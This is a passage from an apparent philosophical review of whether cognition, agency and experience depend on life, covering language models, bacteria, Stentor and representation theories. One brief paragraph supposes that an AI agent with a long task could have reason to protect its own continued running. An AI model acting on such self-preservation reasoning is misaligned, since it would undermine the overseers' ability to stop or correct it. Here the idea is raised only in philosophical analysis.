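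Jaeger also predicted, partly from a claim about the limits of computation, that algorithms could manage only three of the seven features he listed for general intelligence, namely reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four were common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and forming new representations of what one knows. This prediction has held up poorly. Barandiaran and Almendros report that models have passed tests of common sense that researchers designed to be hard for them, and that models can explain jokes. Jaeger might call this mimicry as well, but mimicry can then do much of what he thought required an agent. His account of where an organism's goals come from is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how well machines perform.

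### What kind of agency a language model has

On the classical view of the mind, thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that anyone who holds this view will find it hard to deny that language models are agents. They prefer a definition of agency that one of them published with colleagues in 2009. It has three conditions, and their standard example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

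| Condition for agency | A bacterium | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself as a distinct unit | Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | People build and maintain it, and it is unclear whether "it" is the text, the network or the hardware |
| Normativity: its own survival sets the standards by which it does well or badly | Nutrients sustain it and poisons damage it | Developers choose the measure of error, and failure does not endanger it |
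| Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | It swims up the gradient and absorbs sugar | It reacts to prompts, though agent software lets it partly direct itself |

The third condition excludes cases in which a system benefits from something it did not do. A nurse's care, for example, serves a patient's needs, but the patient has not acted.

Agent software makes the most difference to this condition. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue a plan. An agent's external memory and written plans serve a similar purpose, letting the model write instructions for itself and depend less on the user's next prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such a system partly meets the third condition, but deny that it is a true agent,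 since it fails the other two.

A language model instead has purpose at second hand. People wrote its training texts for their own purposes, so its output is structured like purposeful writing, and later training keeps that output within limits people find acceptable. "Transforming Agency" calls the result an "interlocutor automaton" or a "library-that-talks". The second phrase suits a chatbot answering a question about history. It fits less well for an agent that does things no library does, such as writing a program, running it, reading the error message and fixing the fault.

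The same example weakens one piece of their evidence. They argue that ChatGPT lacks norms of its own because it never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. But an agent that repairs its program has found a mistake without anyone asking. They could correctly answer that developers trained it to respond to error messages this way, but that shows their second condition is about who set the standard rather than whether the system can apply it.

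Their definition is also less tied to life than it first appears. They think a self-sustaining unit can form out of habits as well as out of metabolism. Someone who writes philosophy every day strengthens the habits that make her a philosopher, and being a philosopher gives her new standards, such as wanting to get an argument right. In people these habits depend on a living body, but none of the three conditions is about chemistry. An artificial system whose habits lasted only as long as it exercised them might meet them all. The second premise therefore limits stakes to self-maintaining systems, some of which may not be alive.

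### Values and a body that can come to harm

Heylighen explains how having something at stake could have led to values. Evolution has given organisms what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness often signals poison. More advanced selectors work further ahead, so a person who sees a thorn bush walks around it without feeling the thorns first. Heylighen identifies the cell membrane as the simplest selector, since it lets food in and keeps toxins out.

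In his terms, a language model has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". It is allopoietic, like the car factory, and also *allotelic*, meaning that any goals it forms serve a goal that someone else gave it. If the power fails or the processors overheat, people have to fix the problem, because the model does nothing to keep itself running.

Heylighen infers that AI has no desire to dominate people or eliminate rivals, because organisms acquired that desire by competing for resources. This doesn't follow as easily as he suggests, since an agent with a long task has to keep running to finish it, and so even a goal that came from a user could give it a reason to protect itself. A related worry is that an AI might pursue one goal regardless of the harm it causes. Heylighen replies that language models learn human values along with human knowledge. That may make such behaviour less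 likely, but it is a separate argument from the one about evolved desires.

Heylighen also argues that language models have no feelings. He takes a feeling to be the experience of a situation as good or bad for one's own life, which requires a body that the situation can affect. When a person is upset, hormones, digestion and muscle tension change, and these changes influence what the person does later. When a chatbot writes that it feels anxious, its connection strengths don't change, and deleting the conversation removes every trace of the episode. A robot body wouldn't be enough, because its hard parts need little more than a charged battery. He doesn't restrict feeling to biology, but he thinks nobody can yet build anything as sensitive as an organism.

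A language model's lack of a body is stronger evidence that it has no feelings than the fact that it is unchanged after it writes. A person who can no longer form lasting memories may forget a pain completely and still have felt it. If Heylighen is right about feelings, it is because nothing in a language model is vulnerable while it writes.

Heylighen disagrees with Jaeger on one important point. Jaeger argued that nothing can be relevant to an algorithm, because relevance depends on needs. Heylighen agrees that intelligence has to filter out what doesn't matter, but he thinks language models have acquired such a filter from human writing, which reflects what people care about. The behavior of current models supports Heylighen. It also removes one possible reason for the first premise, that a system with nothing at stake would be unable to filter out irrelevant detail.

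### Whether "derivative" describes the past or the present

These authors all contrast goals that come from inside a system with goals that come from outside. "Outside" could refer to how the system first got its goals, or to how it has them now.

How a system got its goals is a poor basis for the distinction, because organisms did not give themselves their goals either. Bacteria prefer sugar because their ancestors survived and others did not. Heylighen even describes training a language model as a more efficient version of evolution's trial and error. Unlike natural selection, developers have purposes, but a goal instilled for someone else's purposes can still be the organism's own. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep for the shepherds' benefit, yet the urge to herd belongs to the dog. Conversely, nobody designed the replicators that arose from random bytes in BFF, but it would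 be odd to say that they had something at stake.

The best reply is that an organism continually renews its goals through its own activity. A bacterium's parts wear out, so it has to keep rebuilding the receptors and flagella it uses to find sugar, and the sugar supplies the energy and material for the rebuilding. Its preference for sugar therefore lasts only as long as it finds enough sugar. A language model's dispositions are in its connection strengths, which stay the same whether it answers well or badly. Its failures can affect those dispositions only if people respond by retraining or withdrawing it.

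This difference does not depend on how the two systems came about. If chemists assembled an exact copy of a bacterium, they would have supplied its preference for sugar, but the copy would renew that preference just as the original does. Jaeger seems to accept something similar, since he predicts that general artificial intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

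However, organisms also pursue goals that do nothing to keep them alive. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, gives the example of the male funnel-web spider, which can live for many years in his den by ambushing passing prey. To mate, he has to leave it and face the uncertainties outside. The urge to mate belongs to the spider as much as hunger does, but acting on it doesn't renew him. Jaeger treats most self-sacrifice as an exception that benefits offspring or relatives, but that explanation relies on evolutionary history again.

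Renewal is an important part of what makes a goal intrinsic, but it can't be the whole explanation. The spider's metabolism still rebuilds the nerve cells behind the urge, but the genetically modified bacteria that make insulin for people also rebuild the machinery they make it with, and making insulin is hardly one of their goals.

The reply still supports the second and third premises well, at least for the kind of stake that a cell has in finding food, but it supports the first much less. Someone who defines cognition as a kind of information processing can accept everything about renewal and still hold that a language model remembers and infers. They may differ from Dodig-Crnkovic only in how they use the word "cognition", not about any fact.

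### The narrower claim that life matters for experience

Life might be necessary for experience even if it isn't necessary for intelligence. Godfrey-Smith takes roughly this view in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, where he writes that an AI system's processing is "not fake, but it's different". He accepts that a robot can perceive and learn in a broad sense, and argues only that we have no reason to think it could have experiences like ours.

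His argument begins with the scale at which cells work. Metabolism takes place in water, among molecules a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, with much more force than the cell's own parts can exert. A cell works by biasing this "molecular storm" so that a vast number of random movements produces a useful result on average. The biophysicist Peter Hoffman, whose work he draws on, thinks that complex devices can run entirely by themselves only at this scale. Engineers, by contrast, design computers so that small physical disturbances affect them as little as possible.

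A nerve cell that receives the same stimulus several times responds a little differently each time, because its own activity has changed it. Nitric oxide, a small molecule that affects the connections between nerve cells, also passes in and out of blood vessels, so there is no sharp line between the brain's signalling and its metabolism. A brain and a computer can both learn, in the broad sense, while doing very different things in detail. Godfrey-Smith is still a kind of functionalist, because he thinks mental states depend on what a system does, but he thinks the fine details matter more than most functionalists have supposed.

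Godfrey-Smith uses this point against a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. In it, a silicon device does everything a person's brain does, and a switch rapidly passes control of the body back and forth between the two. If silicon produced different experiences, or none, the person's experience would keep changing while their behaviour stayed exactly the same. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience must depend on functional organisation alone. Godfrey-Smith replies that no silicon device could match a brain that closely. Its timing would differ, as would the variation in its responses from one occasion to the next, so the person's behaviour would change too.

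This is a good answer to Chalmers, but it leaves open whether the differences matter for experience. People's brains also differ in timing and variability, but we don't take that as a reason to doubt that other people have experiences.

If metabolism matters so much, perhaps every cell has some experience. As far as Godfrey-Smith knew, every bacterial genome that biologists had sequenced contained genes for signalling, including that of *Carsonella*, an insect-dwelling bacterium with one signalling gene among its 182 genes. If experience is how cognition feels from the inside, then organisms with minimal cognition should have minimal experience. This is the argument for biopsychism, the view that all living things have some experience, which Godfrey-Smith finds more plausible than the view that rocks or phones do.

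He stops short of biopsychism because he thinks a cell has a point of view only in a minimal sense, and that experience requires richer sensing and acting. He thinks it reasonable to see experience as a matter of degree at least from the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, when animals evolved legs, claws and sophisticated eyes. Research on human vision gives his caution some support. One part of the visual system guides movements such as reaching without producing any visual experience. This undermines the idea that experience always accompanies cognition, though it can't show that bacteria have no experience.

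### Seth's biological naturalism and its critics

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) makes a more general case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He separates consciousness from intelligence, which he takes to be about what a system can do. He defines biological naturalism as the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. If this is right, AI could become far more intelligent without becoming conscious. He thinks many people expect consciousness to come with intelligence because they associate the two in themselves, and because fluent language leads them to see a human-like mind behind it.

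Seth argues mainly against substrate independence as it applies to consciousness. In a well-known argument for substrate independence, someone replaces a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, so it seems strange to suppose that consciousness fades. Seth doubts that such parts are possible, partly for Godfrey-Smith's reasons and partly for his own. He cites, for example, a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which found that some electrical spikes in nerve cells protect them from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A spike can therefore be part of a cell's upkeep as well as a signal.

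He offers this as a reason for doubt, not a disproof. It shows how hard it would be to separate what a brain does from what it is made of. But one mechanism may have evolved to serve two functions because that was efficient, and consciousness might depend on only one of them.

Godfrey-Smith welcomes biological naturalism but thinks Seth is wrong about its basis. Seth is drawn to an ambitious form of predictive processing, which explains both perception and action as ways of reducing surprise in what an organism senses. The funnel-web spider is one counterexample, because a male that minimised surprise would never leave his den. Corals are another. They release eggs or sperm into the sea in response to cues from their surroundings, and the timing determines whether these meet others of the same species. But a coral never finds out what happened to them, so better timing can't make its later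 sensations more predictable. If Godfrey-Smith is right, action does not exist for the sake of prediction, which is also a problem for Agüera y Arcas's claim that prediction and intelligence are the same thing.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the features Seth discusses are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI, build chips that depend on precise timing, and give robots bodies. A theory that ties consciousness to such features may soon imply that machines are conscious. If its supporters switch to features machines still lack, they will have to revise the theory whenever engineers reproduce one.

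Seth can accept the first of these outcomes more easily than Kleiner suggests. He says that life need not be carbon-based, and that conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary, uses hybrids of evolved and engineered materials to argue that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of. Such hybrids are a problem for anyone who draws the line at a particular material, but Seth can also accept them, because he draws the line at life and a hybrid might be alive.

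Kleiner instead proposes defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single mathematical description captures what makes organisms conscious. If engineers needed such a description to build a conscious system, they could not build one. But people often make things, such as sourdough bread or tissue grown in a dish, without a complete description of them, so this definition might not exclude artificial consciousness either.

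A biological naturalist could also avoid the problem by saying that consciousness doesn't depend on function at all. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes two hypothetical systems that both learn flexibly, use sophisticated language, cooperate, and give up short-term gains for distant goals, but only one is conscious. On this version of the view, consciousness plays no important part in any of those abilities, which is hard to believe. Godfrey-Smith avoids this result because he expects living and non-living systems to differ in what they do. But he has to explain which differences matter for experience, and neither he nor Seth has yet done so.

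## The view that cognition requires representation, which cells may lack

The writers who tie cognition to self-maintenance count a bacterium as cognitive but not a language model. A standard from the philosophy of mind, that cognition requires representation, can give the opposite result. Representations are internal states that stand for something else, as a thought about milk stands for milk. By this standard, a cell could be alive and good at finding food without being cognitive.

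The philosopher Fred Adams is the main defender of this standard in the dispute over bacteria. In 2001 he and Kenneth Aizawa proposed a "mark of the cognitive", a test to separate processes that are part of cognition from those that only help cause it. They were arguing against the theory that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. Their mark was representation with *non-derived* content. The word "milk" on a shopping list means milk only because people use it that way, whereas a thought about milk has its meaning without anyone interpreting it. Lee notes in *What is cognitive about plant cognition* that the lack of such representations is one reason for doubting that plants are cognitive.

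In 2018 Adams applied similar reasoning to biologists who say that plants and bacteria learn, decide and remember. He thinks they must mean something different by these words than we do when we say that Anna chooses water instead of beer. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo quote his comparison between a plant that folds its leaves in the cold and a garage door that stops when its sensor detects an object. Both respond to information, but in his view neither thinks. He accepts the words as metaphors. His objection is about their literal meaning, so it would hold even if every experiment on learning in single cells succeeded.

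### Three conditions, and a bacterium's signal

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, list what Adams requires of a representation:

- *Aboutness*, which philosophers call intentionality. The state stands for something. If I believe there is milk in the fridge, my belief is about the milk.
- *Aspect*, or intensionality with an "s". The state presents a thing in one way and not another. Adams's example, reported by Sims in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, is a room that is warming up. Anyone who senses the warming also senses the rising average energy of the air molecules, because these are the same event. But she can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules.
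- *Error*. The state can be false. My belief about the milk is false if somebody has finished it. Smoke can indicate a fire, but smoke without a fire is not a false statement.

In *E. coli*, the best candidate for a representation is the signal that connects the receptors to the flagella. The receptors control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, and CheY with phosphate attached makes the cell tumble. When the sugar level rises, less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps swimming straight.

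The signal is arguably about the sugar level, because it varies with recent changes in that level and the cell uses it to steer. Adams would call this information but not yet meaning, since a garage door's sensor does as much. *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality* (2018) argues more generally that scientific theories of content apply to too many things unless they also specify what role the representing state plays.

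Aspect is harder to find. Nothing in the cell seems to distinguish "more sugar" from "more food" or "more occupied receptors", which makes it hard to say when the signal is wrong. When *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it can't use, the signal is false if it means "more food" but true if it means "more occupied receptors".

The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed a similar case in 1986. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bacterium moved there from the southern hemisphere swims up and dies. Its magnet still indicates the magnetic field accurately, so it is unclear whether the magnet misrepresents where the oxygen is or correctly represents only the field. Dretske thought that an organism could escape this ambiguity if it could detect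 the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. No fixed set of stimuli would then always accompany the internal state, so the thing itself would be the best candidate for what the state represents. On this view, whether a cell can represent anything depends partly on whether it can learn.

### Whether the conditions ask too much

Adams says he is defending what cognitive scientists mean by cognition. Sims replies that they study a great deal that doesn't involve concepts. For example, a baseball outfielder can catch a fly ball by running so that it stays in a steady position in his field of view. If Adams answers that such research isn't about cognition, he needs an independent way to identify the research that is. Otherwise, he is using his definition to choose the evidence for it. Scientists also may not share his idea of representation. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed neuroscientists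 and psychologists about the concept, and *Commentary on Favela and Machery* suggests, as a pessimistic reading of the results, that scientists see content in causal terms and are unsure about intentionality.

Sims's reply rebuts Adams's appeal to usage, but there are other ways to defend a representational standard. Sims describes a less demanding one from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who holds that perception must be capable of being accurate or inaccurate, and that accuracy is different from usefulness for survival. Burge tentatively concluded that perception in this sense extends as far as spiders. So a standard that requires the possibility of error need not restrict cognition to humans, although it may still exclude bacteria.

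Segundo-Ortin and Calvo make a different objection, that Adams builds one theory of how anticipation works into its definition. During the night, the leaves of the mallow *Lavatera cretica* turn to face where the sun will rise. Adams agrees that anticipation sounds like a cognitive ability, but says that this case counts only if the mechanism involves representations of the future. The objection is fair, though Adams has good reason to ask about the mechanism, since a street lamp on a timer also comes on before dark without any cognition.

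Sims agrees with Adams that aboutness marks cognition, but thinks it comes in degrees, from the states that steer a bacterium to human beliefs. He measures the degree by how far ahead a state lets an organism prepare. Strangely, this would rank a tree that goes dormant as the days shorten, preparing for conditions months away, above the outfielder, who is looking a few seconds ahead. Sims associates preparing further ahead with having more interacting levels of control, and perhaps those levels would be a better measure.

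### What a flatworm's body pattern represents

Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that bodies meet Adams's conditions in a basic form even outside the brain. When a planarian flatworm is cut in two, the pieces grow back what is missing. A pattern of voltages across the worm's tissues determines how many heads the cells will build, and experimenters can change this pattern. A worm with one head can therefore carry the pattern for two heads, which has no visible effect until the worm is injured.

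This is a good case of aboutness. The pattern can't simply reflect the worm's present anatomy, because the two can differ. It guides growth towards a body that doesn't exist yet, and growth stops when that body is complete.

The case that the pattern can be in error is weaker. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that tissues can misread the pattern or respond wrongly to other signals, and then build something abnormal. In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopper's list with one written by a detective who is following him. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping. The worm's pattern resembles the shopper's list. Cells that build one head when the pattern specifies two have failed to carry it out, but the pattern isn't false. This doesn't disqualify it as a representation, because human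 desires can't be false either and they are certainly about things. But the worm's tissues have shown content more like that of a desire than that of a belief.

On aspect, Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that the voltages are arbitrary signs, which don't spell out the forces that shape a head and work only because the cells interpret them in a shared way. But a sign can be arbitrary without presenting its object under one aspect. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although she was the same woman. A comparable case in a flatworm would require two patterns that specify the same body but that the cells treat differently, for some reason connected with what the patterns specify. The flatworm evidence includes no such case.

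The evidence also concerns many cells working together in an animal, so it doesn't show whether a single bacterium has a stored target of this kind.

### Figdor's objection from descent

The philosopher Carrie Figdor is concerned more with the practice of defining abilities by what they do than with representation. *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (Figdor 2022) starts from a distinction that biologists use for other traits. A *character* is a trait that they identify across species, and a *phenotype* is the form it takes in one species. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk are very different phenotypes of the same character. They are the same character because of their evolutionary history, and neither appearance nor function is a reliable guide to that history.

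For Figdor, a bacterium and a person may both fit the description of anticipation in Lyon's toolkit without sharing an ability. Abilities evolve along with the bodily parts that carry them out. If the toolkit is the same in all organisms, some behavioural traits must have stayed the same through the origin of complex cells and of many-celled bodies. She finds that implausible without more evidence, though she says she isn't arguing against basal cognition itself.

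Separate ancestry would not show that bacteria lack cognition, just as ferns and clubmosses both have leaves even though those leaves evolved separately. Figdor (2023), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, thinks it likely that many cognitive traits evolved independently in different lineages. The field needs definitions that are more specific than "keeps information about the past" but don't simply describe the human version.

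Research on scrub jays shows what such a definition might look like. The birds can recall what food they hid, where and when. The psychologist Endel Tulving denied that this was episodic memory, the memory of one's own past experiences, because he thought only humans are aware of reliving their past. Nicola Clayton and James Russell suggested that the essential element of episodic memory is the viewer's spatial perspective on the remembered event, which a jay could have in its own way. Figdor thinks most of this work remains to be done.

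Her argument also counts against Adams. She thinks using human thought as the standard for cognition is as mistaken as judging all skulls against a cat's, which zoologists don't do. Adams took his conditions from human beliefs and concepts, so they may describe human cognition rather than cognition in general.

Chis-Ciure and Levin answer Figdor with Levin's rule that a psychological description is justified if it leads to new discoveries. This doesn't meet her objection, because a description can be useful for two things that have nothing else in common. The same pair of equations, for example, describes certain oscillating chemical reactions and the rise and fall of predator and prey populations, although the reactions involve no predation. Levin can ignore the objection if he only wants to predict and control tissues, but not if he wants to say that human memory is an elaboration of what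 cells do.

### What follows for language models

A language model seems to do better than a bacterium on Adams's conditions, particularly aspect. A model trained on Superman stories will write that Lois Lane admires Superman and overlooks Clark Kent, although they are the same man. The model can also work out what Lois would do if she learned the secret, which requires it to connect the two names without treating them as interchangeable. This counts against the sceptical objection that the model is only responding to two different names.

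There is also some evidence for aboutness. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same general type on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever giving it an image of the board. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Such an internal state could also be wrong, if it put a piece in the wrong place and the network predicted an illegal move.

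Adams and Aizawa's requirement of non-derived content is more of an obstacle, because the words in a model's training text got their meanings from people. But nobody assigned a meaning to the activity inside the Othello network, as people do to the words in a notebook. Li's team had to discover what the activity represented, and it affected the network's predictions whether or not anyone was reading it.

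Some philosophers think that good performance can't show whether a model has the right kind of representations. *Rethinking intelligence*, a 2025 conference abstract, sets out an argument that Alex Grzankowski developed from Dretske's work. According to this argument, intelligence requires internal states that have meaning and that cause behaviour because of what they mean, and tests based only on a model's inputs and outputs can't detect such states. Such tests would therefore give no reason to call the model intelligent.

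The abstract rejects the first premise because many definitions of intelligence in psychology, neuroscience and AI don't mention representation. It also argues that meaning doesn't cause behaviour even in people, because the physical state produces the behaviour and we use its meaning to explain it. If intelligence required meanings that act as causes, humans would not be intelligent. The abstract recommends judging intelligence by success, complexity of mechanism and conditions of learning. It still ranks language models below people in important respects by these criteria, partly because the models need far more examples.

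Dretske answered the causal worry by arguing that meaning can explain why a system came to be wired as it is, even if it has no effect at the moment of action. Training strengthened certain connections in the Othello network because the activity they carried corresponded to the board. This answer helps the case for representation in language models, and it may do the same for bacteria if natural selection can play the same role as training.

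Figdor's approach leads to a different result, because evolutionary characters belong to organisms and a language model isn't on the tree of life. She doesn't infer from this that machines lack cognition, because she thinks there are three legitimate schemes for using the word.

| Scheme | What it takes to be cognitive | Plants | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Abilities like those of human thinkers | Not cognitive | Not cognitive |
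| Cybernetic | Using information and feedback to pursue goals, in any material | Cognitive | Can be cognitive |
| Phylogenetic | Characters defined by comparing species | Open question | Outside its scope |

On her account, writers who find cognition in bacteria and plants usually use the cybernetic scheme and describe its goals as survival and reproduction. Nothing in that scheme is essentially biological, so they can't use it to exclude machines unless, like Lyon, they stipulate that only organisms count.

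Figdor still thinks it is an open question how the cybernetic and phylogenetic schemes are related, because nobody knows which biological details matter to cognition. In a 2026 project description, *Biological Modality and the Mind/Body Problem*, she writes that ruling out cognition in artificial devices "seems premature". In *The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem* (2026), she ties the different types of mind to evolutionary descent and considers how this affects claims about possible AI consciousness.

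### Doing without a definition

The philosopher Colin Allen argued in 2017 that cognitive science doesn't need to define cognition. Researchers can investigate how a particular bird, cell or program solves a particular problem, and their results don't depend on whether they call it cognitive. Chis-Ciure and Levin favour this approach. They quote the biologist Lars Chittka, who sees no clear boundary between simple learning and cognition. The same neural circuits that link one stimulus with another can also learn a logical rule, such as responding to either of two signals but not to both.

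Researchers can reasonably study cognition without an agreed definition of it, as biologists do with life. But biologists agree about most cases of life and argue about a few, such as viruses, while people who study cognition disagree about bacteria, plants and machines, which include most of the candidates.

Without a definition of cognition, there is no general answer to whether all living things are cognitive. One can still ask whether a bacterium stores information or an AI model corrects its mistakes, and those may be better questions. But it is harder to maintain that these are all examples of one thing. If bacterial memory and human memory are of the same kind, a discovery about one gives some reason to expect something similar in the other. If they share only a name, researchers have to justify each comparison separately, and the claim that human intelligence elaborates on what cells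 do would have to be argued ability by ability.

Allen suggested "adaptive information-processing" as a deliberately loose, neutral label for what cognitive science studies. Figdor observes that its neutrality depends on what "adaptive" means. If the word has its biological meaning, the label excludes artificial systems, and if it doesn't, the label is another name for the cybernetic scheme.

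## Whether cells and plants learn, remember and decide: the experiments

The evidence that cells and plants learn, remember and decide is uneven, even apart from Adams's conditions for representation. Biologists understand one kind of bacterial memory in molecular detail, but after more than a century of experiments they still disagree about whether any single cell can learn that one event predicts another.

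### How a bacterium compares now with a few seconds ago

*E. coli* is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the sugar concentration is almost the same at both ends of the cell. Comparing the concentration from one moment to the next works better, because the cell swims ten or more times its own length in a second. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria do this, using *Salmonella*, a close relative. They quickly mixed swimming cells into a solution with a higher, uniform concentration of an attractive chemical. Although no direction was now better than any other, the cells swam smoothly for a while, as they do when heading up a gradient, before returning to their usual mixture of runs and tumbles.

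The fast part of the mechanism works as follows:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane control CheA, the enzyme that attaches phosphate to the small protein CheY. When an attractive chemical binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active.
2. CheY with phosphate drifts through the cell to the motors that turn the flagella.
3. The motors normally turn anticlockwise, which gathers the flagella into a bundle and drives the cell forward for about a second. CheY makes them turn clockwise. The bundle comes apart, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new, random direction.
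4. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY within a fraction of a second, so the signal stays up to date.

With only these parts, a cell in a sugary place would tumble rarely even if it were swimming away from the best spot. A slower process prevents this. One enzyme, CheR, attaches chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them, working faster when CheA is active. The tags make CheA more active, which counteracts the effect of sugar. A standard simplified model expresses this in two equations:

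*a* = *F*(*m* − ln *c*)

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*)

Here *c* is the concentration of sugar, *a* is the activity of CheA, *m* is the amount of tagging, *k* sets how fast the tagging changes, and *F* is a function that increases with *m* and decreases with *c*. The second equation means that tags accumulate while CheA's activity is below a fixed level, *a*₀, and disappear while it is above that level. At any steady concentration, *a* therefore returns to *a*₀ and the cell tumbles at its normal rate. If the concentration rises, *a* stays low until enough tags accumulate to restore it, and the cell keeps swimming straight in the meantime. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg inferred from the cells' responses that *E. coli* in effect compares the concentration over the last second with the concentration over the three seconds before it.

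Lyon and Cheng argue that such a comparison requires at least a short-term memory. This is hard to deny if "memory" is used as broadly as they use it, because the tags carry information about the past that the present sugar level does not, and the cell uses that information to steer. But the memory is a running value that new conditions soon overwrite. A car's cruise control can also follow the second equation, and only the clause about existential needs excludes it from Lyon's definition of cognition.

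*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) defines learning as a persistent and adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience. Chemotaxis also does not meet this definition, because the bacterium's rule for responding to sugar stays the same even as the tags change from moment to moment.

Newer evidence suggests that a bacterium's history can affect it for longer. The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Georgia Tech experimented on *E. coli*. Cells that had experienced alternating abundance and scarcity of food adapted to new food far faster than cells from a stable environment, even though their immediate conditions were identical. According to Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*, such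 memories last across generations. This may be because cells retain proteins they made during earlier changes and share them with their daughter cells when they divide. That would be memory in Lyon's sense, but it would fade as growth diluted the proteins.

### A pond cell that stops reacting to taps

The best evidence for learning in a single cell comes from *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long. It anchors itself and filters food from the water, and it contracts into a ball when something disturbs it. Contracting protects the cell but interrupts its feeding. If an experimenter taps the dish at regular intervals, the cells gradually stop contracting. This weakening response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation, one of the simplest forms of learning in animals.

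The cells' weaker response might be fatigue rather than habituation. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* says that habituation differs from fatigue because it is reversible, but a tired muscle also recovers with rest. A better test is whether the cells still respond to a different stimulus. In 1973 David Wood reported that *Stentor* cells that had habituated to one kind of stimulus still responded to another, so they were still able to contract.

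In *Stentor*, the gradual decline in response is partly an effect of averaging. Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023) followed individual cells and found that each switches abruptly between a responsive state and an unresponsive one. The smooth curve appears only across a population, as more cells switch. Training changes the chance that a single cell will switch.

Animals that have habituated and then rested often habituate faster the second time, an effect called potentiation. Wood found this in *Stentor* in 1969, but the cells might not have recovered fully from the first session. A Harvard team tested this possibility by giving cells two series of 60 taps, with one, two or three minutes between taps and a rest of one, two, three or five hours between the series. They used 100 cells for each of the 12 combinations, which gave 144,000 responses.

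*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* describes how the team distinguished faster learning from incomplete recovery by plotting how quickly the response was declining against how responsive the cells still were. The second series followed a different curve from the first, whereas if the cells had only failed to recover, it would have started further along the same curve. A reviewer who had long suspected incomplete recovery called this result "very strong and important". The result suggests that *Stentor* has a short-lived memory, which fades during the rest, and a longer-lasting one that speeds up relearning.

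Researchers are beginning to identify the molecules involved in *Stentor*'s learning. Wallace Marshall's group at the University of California, San Francisco, jolted the cells once a minute (UCSF, 2026). The results suggest that each jolt lets calcium into the cell, and that the calcium prompts an enzyme called CaMKII to attach chemical tags to certain proteins. Nerve cells also use CaMKII to change the sensitivity of their receptors. Long-term memory in animals usually depends on making new proteins, so the group expected drugs that block protein production to impair learning. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that two such drugs, cycloheximide and puromycin, sped up learning instead. The cells also passed the learned change on to their daughter cells.

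UCSF adds that learning may be a fundamental feature of life, but these experiments can't support so broad a claim. *Stentor* has a nucleus and is more closely related to people than to bacteria. So even if it inherited its way of learning from an ancestor it shares with us, that ancestor could have lived long after the first cells.

### Decisions and mazes

In the early twentieth century the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings studied how a related species, *Stentor roeseli*, responded to repeated irritation. A cell might first bend away, then reverse the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, then contract, and finally let go and swim off. Jennings took this as a sign of learning, because the same stimulus came to produce a different response.

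For decades most experts dismissed Jennings's finding because a later attempt to repeat it had failed. Gershman and colleagues point out that the later experimenters had used a different species of *Stentor*. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena used the same species as Jennings and confirmed the sequence, although individual cells varied in which steps they took. They also found that a cell's choice between contracting again and letting go was consistent with a fair coin toss. The cell selects among several actions, and earlier irritation affects which one it takes, but the final choice seems to depend more on chance than on weighing options.

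The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* became famous for solving mazes. It is a single cell with many nuclei and can grow large enough to cover a dish. It moves by pumping fluid through a network of tubes. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould fill a small maze and then put food at two openings. Over several hours it withdrew from the dead ends and kept one thick tube along the shortest route between the food sources. Where two alternative stretches differed in length by only about 2 per cent, it kept either one.

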